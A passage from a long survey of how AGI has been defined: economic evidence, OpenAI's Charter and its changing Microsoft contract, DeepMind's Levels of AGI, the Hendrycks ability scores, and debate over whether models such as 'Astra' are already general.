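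Policy also causes some of the delay. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes removing bureaucracy that makes advanced AI unnecessarily difficult to use in government. This proposal assumes that diffusion can be sped up, and that bureaucracy could hold back even superintelligent AI.

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the two camps agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology until "strong AGI" appears, if it does, and that high benchmark scores are not the same as automating real work. They disagree about how much would change after strong AGI appeared.

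### Economic figures and mathematical proofs in 2026

By late 2026 AI's abilities had grown much faster than its measured effect on the economy. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, followed in November, also made with AI.

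Diffusion hardly matters in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to rebuild a factory or change a law before it counts. A proof also adds almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, so these results are good evidence of capability but no evidence of economic impact.

The best-known economic estimate concerns the buildings and computers behind AI. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP. Furman estimated that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent in total, or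 about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

Such estimates depend heavily on how economists treat imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that calculations of AI's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from 92 per cent to about zero. Furman's treatment of imports seems right for GDP, though he stresses that his result comes from "just one model".

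The 0.3 per cent is the effect of building data centres. Furman left any gains in productivity out of the simulation, so the figure would be the same if the computers did nothing useful once they were installed. It shows that even a historic construction boom has had a modest effect on the country's output, but it doesn't measure how much AI is changing people's work.

Output per hour of work is more relevant, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name a pervasive rise in productivity as a key sign of their middle level. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, judged AI's contribution small so far and thought the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI.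 Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes a Stanford economist's more optimistic argument that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment.

That argument relies on the "J-curve", in which measured productivity stalls or dips before it rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm sells a tenth less and pays for the same hours, so its output per hour falls by 10 per cent, although the redesign may be worth a great deal later. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, illustrates such a transition, in which technology becomes more capable before the statistics show it. The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak figures, but until productivity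 rises, those figures are equally consistent with a technology that will never raise it.

The figures show that nothing on the scale of Karnofsky's definition had yet reached the American economy as a whole. They are much less useful for judging whether such a change has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent, and was extraordinary because it continued for decades. One year at 2.1 per cent could be the start of something similar or nothing unusual.

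Economic statistics would also largely miss some of the transformations Karnofsky had in mind. If a government used AI to watch all its citizens, the change could be enormous and very hard to reverse, but GDP would mostly reflect what the government spent on the system.

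## OpenAI's Charter and its contract with Microsoft: AGI defined by economic work

Economic statistics show what AI can do only after firms have changed how they work. A quicker way to find out is to ask which paid jobs a machine could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Nils Nilsson proposed this in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* OpenAI later based its best-known definition of AGI on a similar idea, and AGI became a term in its contract with Microsoft.

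### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides present it beside the Turing test and list sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, computer programmer and roofer's helper. Turing hid the players so that only intellectual ability would count, but some of Nilsson's jobs involve physical work, such as cleaning hotel rooms or carrying roof tiles, which a machine can't do without some kind of body.

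MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) compares the employment test with two others that also call for a robot. One is based on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the other, which Goertzel suggested, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes like any other student and gets its degree. MIRI considers the employment test even more demanding, which seems right, since many graduates couldn't do a job such as roofing.

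A high fraction would not prove that any one machine was general. Engineers could raise the fraction by writing a separate program for each job, much as Feigenbaum's group had written one set of rules for ketones and another for amines. For passing the test, Nilsson recommended general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs from teachers, but the test doesn't require them.

### What the Charter settles and what it leaves open

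In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it meant to follow. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably". A program exactly as good as a typical bookkeeper would count towards his fraction but not towards OpenAI's "most". The Charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, though, and the average bookkeeper is much easier to outperform than the best one. It also leaves open whether doing the same work faster or more cheaply is enough.

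The word "autonomous" rules out tools such as spreadsheets, which add better than any accountant but need a person to decide what to add. It is harder to say how much help a "highly" autonomous system may have. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an example at an investors' conference in April 2026, in a talk published as *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). One of his engineers wrote a design document for a complicated optimisation, gave it to a model and went to bed. By morning the model had written the code, found that it was slow, measured where the time was going and fixed it, which the engineer had expected to take his team a week. The model worked alone overnight, but a person had already worked out what to build, so whether it was highly autonomous depends on whether writing the design document was part of the job.

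"Economically valuable" leaves out hobbies and most games, but it doesn't sort tasks cleanly, since looking after a toddler is paid work in a nursery and unpaid work at home. The phrase also covers physical work such as nursing and building. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World in 2024 that the leading AI systems were already general, but that trouble with long tasks and physical ones kept them from fully replacing human labour. A system that exists only on a computer will struggle to do "most" work if that includes everything people get paid for, but the standard is far lower if it includes only desk work.

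The Charter defines AGI by the paid work a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Gubrud's definition was also based on work, but in industrial and military operations. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over "AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit, which treats deploying AGI as separate from building it. It also expected AI to have a broad effect on society before AGI, so a large effect can't be what marks AGI's arrival.

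OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning work. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans". A brilliant AI adviser that needed a person to carry out every suggestion might meet this definition but not the Charter's.

In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to judge whether the other project's system would meet its definition of AGI, and how close the project was to building it.

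### Counting tasks or counting wages

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. Suppose a town has only six kinds of paid work, and an AI system does four of them better than people.

| Work | Wages paid per year | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' emails | $6 million | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | $8 million | Yes |
| Translating documents | $2 million | Yes |
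| Planning delivery routes | $4 million | Yes |
| Nursing | $45 million | No |
| Repairing buildings | $35 million | No |

The system outperforms people at four of the six kinds of work, or 67 per cent, so it is AGI if each kind counts equally. It isn't AGI if they are weighted by wages, because those four account for only $20 million of the $100 million total. A robot that could do only the last two jobs would be AGI by wages (80 per cent) but not by number (33 per cent).

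Whether the system passes by number also depends on how finely you divide the work. If you split nursing into dressing wounds, giving medicines, lifting patients, checking blood pressure and talking to relatives, the town has ten kinds of work and the system is better at only four, so it now fails by number too.

Counting by wages avoids this problem, because splitting a job doesn't change the total. But wages depend on how people use the system. If every employer in the town gave it the four desk jobs, they would stop paying people to do them. The next year's wages would total $80 million, all for nursing and repairs, and the system's share of paid work would have fallen from 20 per cent to zero because employers had adopted it. The obvious remedy is to fix the list of jobs at some date, as Karnofsky did in his longer definition of transformative AI, which refers to the jobs of 2016 and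 accepts either way of counting. OpenAI specified neither a date nor a way of counting, an omission that matters much more in a contract than in a statement of principles.

### How AGI got into the contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison traced the terms through the companies' public statements. OpenAI said in 2019 that it needed a lot of money for computing, and that building a product to raise it would distract from research. It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

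Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. This allowed OpenAI to sell the technology it had without giving up the AGI it hoped to build. OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, a promise that would have been hard to keep if one company already held the rights.

Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. So the company making the decision had a large interest in the answer. Bostrom told TRT World that, in practice, AGI is whatever level of intelligence OpenAI chooses as the point where its obligations to Microsoft end. The joke had a serious point, much like Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test.

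### A hundred billion dollars

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before. According to a summary of the report that Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents OpenAI had sent to investors put that sum at about $100 billion.

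Neither company has published this term. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports instead that the clause used almost exactly the Charter's wording. Both accounts could be right if the contract added a profit condition to the Charter's definition, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the text.

An "ability to generate" profits is technically a capability, since the profits don't have to have been made yet. But unlike an ability to translate, it depends on the market as well as the machine. Suppose OpenAI builds a system whose work is worth $150 billion to customers and costs $40 billion to run. With no serious competitor, OpenAI could charge close to the full value and make nearly $110 billion, so the system would pass. If a rival then releases an equally good system, competition might push the total price down to $50 billion. The profit would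 be $10 billion and the system would fail, although it could do everything it did before.

A new law or an expensive shortage of chips could have the same result. No laboratory test could settle whether a system had met the threshold, and the only convincing proof would be the profits themselves. In practice, the threshold therefore defines AGI by its effects, whatever its wording. It doesn't measure generality either, since a program that only placed advertisements would qualify if it earned enough.

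The number came from the cap on investors' returns, so it makes more sense as a condition of payment than as a definition of intelligence. It protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, since investors had to be able to expect their full return first. It also reversed the 2019 arrangement, in which reaching AGI would end the commercial deal. Under the reported threshold, the deal had to pay off in full before anything could count as AGI.

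### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, and this time they published the main terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). In the announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or state the standard the panel would apply. In February 2026 they said that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged but did not give the definition.

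The new agreement also made less depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would end in 2030 anyway). Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would face limits based on computing power, which engineers can measure.

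The panel had little time to act before the companies replaced the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) published the new terms, which still apply as of December. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Irish Times reported the same. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

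| Period | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board (reported) | Its rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify it (published) | Revenue share, exclusivity and research methods (published) |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing |

Several figures for OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft come only from news reports. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) puts the share at 20 per cent but notes that neither company has publicly confirmed it. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives a figure for the cap on these payments that does not appear in the published terms. A source told The Irish Times that the cap was probably annual, which is hard to reconcile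 with the "total cap" Microsoft announced.

Infobae reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ending in September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its sales. Microsoft didn't disclose how much of this was revenue share and how much was payment for cloud services. Under the previous agreement, a verdict that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence would have stopped the revenue share.

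Some critics think the vagueness of those words helps the industry. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI attract investment partly because nobody can check them. He contrasts AGI with narrowly defined technologies such as insulin, whose failures are obvious and harder to recover from. His argument is plausible for speeches and fundraising, but vagueness was a drawback in the Microsoft deal. Microsoft, the partner with the most money at stake, gave up its exclusive rights to be free of it.

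### Doubts and declarations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had cooled on the term AGI by August 2025, when he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term". He said that people used too many definitions, and that the one based on doing much of the world's work was flawed because work keeps changing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he described OpenAI's aim as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the differences hardly mattered. The new principles he published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

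Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called AGI an imprecise term with too much science fiction and hype attached. His powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, work on tasks by itself for days or weeks, and do anything a person can do through a computer, though it would have no body. This description settles points that the Charter leaves open, such as which humans to compare the AI with and whether physical work such as nursing counts. It defines AI by capability, with a very high standard of performance, and does not include economic value.

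Brockman, by contrast, said in the April 2026 talk that OpenAI had a formal definition but that "everyone has their own intuitions about what AGI is", and that by his own the company was about 80 per cent of the way there. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor, as ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reports. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

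Under the agreement of October 2025, a formal declaration of this kind by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel. By September 2026 there was no panel to convince and no payment depended on the declaration, which made the claim much easier to make. Brockman may still have been sincere, since Astra was a much stronger model than its predecessors.

Huang had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" earlier in the year, according to Business Today. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents. An agent's popularity is weak evidence of how many kinds of task it can do. Huang also has an obvious interest in making the claim, and his September post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that had trained Astra and another 400,000 on the way. In 2024 he had at least made a checkable prediction,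 that within five years AI would do well on every test anyone could think of.

The AGI Society noted that neither man named a definition or a test in September. This is odd in Brockman's case because, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he praised Turing for proposing a test instead of arguing about the word "intelligent", and he agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. Marcus, by contrast, responded to Huang with ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

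The Charter's definition was still available, but it gives a less clear answer than either statement. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. For Goertzel that counts against calling it AGI. But a worker who does the same job faster outperforms a slower one, so under the Charter Astra's speed could count in its favour.

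The harder condition in OpenAI's definition is that a system must outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. Astra's evaluations covered programming, science, cybersecurity and professional work on a computer, and OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software. That score doesn't show whether people would have done better on the same tasks. It also gives no information about the work of the cleaners and roofers' helpers on Nilsson's list, which OpenAI's definition covers too, as long as someone pays for it.

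## DeepMind's Levels of AGI: capability judged apart from use

A score of 72.6 per cent on a test of office software is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same tasks. In November 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published a scheme that ranks machines against people. They rated each system on how well it does its tasks and on whether its range of tasks is narrow or general. Whether anyone uses the system does not affect its rating.

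### Six principles from nine definitions

Morris and colleagues began with nine earlier attempts to define AGI or something close to it, including Turing's imitation game, Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's Charter. In another of the nine, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked the idea of a long, complicated task in the open world, but worried about the risks of giving a machine profit as its only aim.

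They concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

1. It concerns what a system can do, whatever happens inside it.
2. It covers both generality and performance.
3. It requires cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. It depends on a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Its tests use realistic tasks that people value, a property known as ecological validity.
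6. It marks stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

Metacognitive tasks involve managing your own thinking, such as learning a new skill or noticing that you need help. Morris and colleagues made them a requirement because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The General Problem Solver and Deep Blue would both fail this requirement. The sixth principle comes from the car industry, which grades self-driving technology in levels so that engineers and regulators can discuss it in the same terms.

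### The grid

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None in 2023 |
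| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

(Morris and colleagues later renamed level 4 "Exceptional".)

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 out of 100 people in the comparison group, which contains only adults who already have the skill. For writing in English, the group is people who are literate and fluent in it. This makes the general column demanding, because a system at the 50th percentile in translation, law and programming would match an average translator, an average lawyer and an average programmer, and hardly anyone is all three. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched many older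 definitions, but it requires a wider range of skills than any one person has.

A system's overall rating is the highest level that it at least matches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI.

A system's level depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system is at the 95th, 92nd, 91st, 55th and 20th percentiles on five tasks. If three of the five tasks are enough, the lowest result that counts is the 91st percentile, and the system is an Expert. If it takes four, the lowest is the 55th, and the system is Competent. If it takes all five, the lowest is the 20th, and the system is Emerging. Morris and colleagues did not set a proportion. They expected it to be very high, but probably below 100 per cent because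 people are inconsistent too.

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this. A program that could handle only medicine and law would have to go in one of the two generality columns, and neither fits it well.

The levels do help with the argument over whether AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that it did, while OpenAI said it was still to come. Morris and colleagues placed the first claim at Emerging AGI and the definition in OpenAI's Charter three levels higher, at Virtuoso AGI, so both sides could be right about the same chatbot.

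### Potential, not deployment

Morris and colleagues based AGI on potential so that legal, social, ethical and safety questions would not affect judgements about what a machine can do. If AGI required use, a program that diagnoses patients could be AGI in a country that allows it but not in one that bans it, and a court ruling could change its status. The program would also stop being AGI if electricity became so expensive that firms went back to employing people, even though the program itself had not changed.

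Judging capability apart from use also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues leaned towards including dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or doing advanced biochemistry, in tests for AGI. Researchers can test for these in a sealed environment, but if the definition of AGI required deployment, nobody could confirm that a system with these abilities was AGI until it was already in use. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that publishing the tests might help malicious people train systems to have those abilities.

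"Levels of AGI" also treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability. Its second scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts alone. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Driving lessons, for example, would still need ordinary cars even if fully self-driving cars existed. The OpenAI Charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems" combines what a machine can do with how much people let it do by itself.

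Potential is harder to observe than use, however, as the paper's example of DALL-E 2 shows. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But most users could not write the detailed prompts needed to get its best pictures, so in practice it might be only Competent. The researchers concluded that tests should approximate the performance people actually get.

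This seems to weaken the fourth principle by bringing back the conditions of use, but the two are compatible if a test imitates those conditions without requiring that anyone has adopted the system. A driving test, for example, takes place on real roads but doesn't require the learner to have a job as a driver.

### Tasks that people value

The fifth principle brings usefulness back by calling for AGI tests made up of tasks that people value. Morris and colleagues counted social and artistic value as well as economic value. Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent credit for doing well in any simple environment, even one that only rewards pressing "up" and "down" in turn. Morris and colleagues would give no credit for that, because people don't value the task.

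Usefulness only helps determine which tasks count. The definition still concerns capability, because a machine locked in a laboratory could pass every test. But the rating now depends partly on people's preferences, which can change while the machine stays the same. Suppose people value 100 tasks and a system does 60 of them well. Machines then make 30 of those 60 so cheap and easy that people no longer consider them worth testing. The system now does 30 of the remaining 70 tasks, so it no longer does most of them.

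The Charter has a similar problem with wages, but it is probably milder here, since schools still teach arithmetic half a century after cheap calculators appeared. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify which tasks a system should be tested on, how many it must pass or whether some are compulsory. This makes it easier to show that a system isn't AGI at a given level than to show that it is, because one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

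### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing list. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, an expert on intelligence tests. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones below those.

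*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues started with 16 broad abilities, left out six that are physical or sensory, and defined their ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
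| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recalling the gist of a story later on | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Producing ideas quickly without making up facts | 4 | 4 |
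| Vision | Noticing what is missing from an object | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scores are more than a year old and describe models that newer ones have overtaken, but the pattern is still interesting. GPT-5 had nearly full marks for school subjects and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues thought developers were hiding such gaps with "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't remember last week's conversation can reread the whole transcript each time, but this takes a lot of computation and would not work for a project that lasts weeks.

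The total can hide gaps too. A system could score 90 without being able to store any new long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommended publishing the ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the total, which is a plain average, with a measure based on coherence. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would get zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

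Hendrycks and colleagues separated intelligence from economic value more firmly than Morris and colleagues did. They called their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and pointed out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They used a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. Their definition of AGI does not include physical work. They said that some important types of AI could arrive before AGI or after it. Like transformative AI, Replacement AI describes a change in society, but it also specifies what causes the change.

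*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the Hendrycks definition with using a list of abilities that psychologists fixed in advance, so a company can't meet it by choosing the subjects its model is good at. But a system could cover all ten areas and still be unable to cope with something new. The definition also leaves unclear whether doing each task on request is enough.

A more basic problem is that the ten areas come from human test results. Like the *g* factor, they are patterns in how scores vary from person to person, and machines' scores may not vary in the same way. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers would need to check whether tests from psychology suit computers.

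### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

DeepMind published its own list of cognitive faculties in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Legg, objected that existing tests did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Eight of their ten proposed faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

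They would measure a system in three steps. Researchers first test it on many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen, and have the results checked independently. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten entries with no overall score, which avoids the amnesia problem.

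In 2023, Morris and colleagues compared a system with people skilled at each task, whereas Burnell and colleagues later compared it with secondary-school graduates in general. A system could beat half of the graduates at legal reasoning and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. The new standard is closer to the ordinary idea of human-level ability but lower for specialist work.

Burnell and colleagues included three made-up profiles and none of a real system. They said that good tests were still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they were working with academics to create them. They also separated ability from use, saying that a company about to deploy a system should test it on the actual job. They thought such tests could help predict economic effects, which cognitive tests alone can't do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly separates progress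 in AI, which it treats as a rise in a system's Legg-Hutter score, from progress in technology or society.

### The claim that language models are already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the chatbots of 2023 made up court cases and got simple sums wrong, but argued that people would later see these models as the first true examples of AGI. They thought a system without any flaws, including the ones people have, would be a superintelligence.

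Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser objects that people don't work this way, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

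The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took up the claim in *Nature* in February 2026. They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they then removed demands that no individual meets, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. They also thought that intelligence need not work as it does in a human brain, and that speed and profitability may result from intelligence but are not part of it.

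The remaining evidence is the kind we use to judge other people. Chen and colleagues sorted it into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. In one study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. They concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

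Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who takes one year.

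That is true of chess, but a slow learner is at a disadvantage on tasks nobody has foreseen. This is why Chollet defined intelligence as learning efficiency. Bach's objection was stronger before Astra learned ARC's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. Astra's training still took far more data and computing than any child needs, so whether it learns efficiently depends on whether you count that training.

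Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is about a different ability, which Chen and colleagues would probably put in their third tier. Most people don't reach that tier either. An objection he had raised about earlier models is harder for them to answer. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that these models failed his test of sending a robot to college because their knowledge was frozen once training ended. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, which points to the same weakness. An ordinary student can store long-term memories, so the standard isn't superhuman.

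In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging by behaviour at all. He wrote that we trust a quick look at fruit in a shop, but would stop trusting it if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. Similarly, good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in a person, whose origins we know about, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce them. This is a reasonable point about understanding, but it matters less for definitions based on capability, because a machine that could reliably do every task would have that capability however it worked.

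Daniel Story pointed out an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They defined general intelligence by what people can do, but when critics said that machines without bodies can't do some of these things, they replied that requiring those abilities was biased in favour of humans. They seem to rely on the human standard to reach their conclusion and on a looser one to answer critics. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding physical tasks from the start.

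In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that Chen and colleagues had confused success on benchmarks with flexibility in the real world. They described an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdict as people, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. This is good evidence that a model can match people on a test without matching them elsewhere.

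Their economic evidence is weaker. They criticised definitions of AGI based on economic work, but also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. This evidence would count heavily against the claim if AGI required deployment, but if AGI requires only potential, the small effect could also mean that firms have been slow to use a capable machine.

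### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

In September 2026, Huang and Brockman's statements about Astra gave the AGI Society a new claim to examine. Its researchers collected the tests people had proposed and looked for Astra's result on each. Their list included Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, the ARC games, DeepMind's levels, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. They noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

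OpenAI had published many scores for Astra, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra scored much lower on tests of longer practical work, with 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

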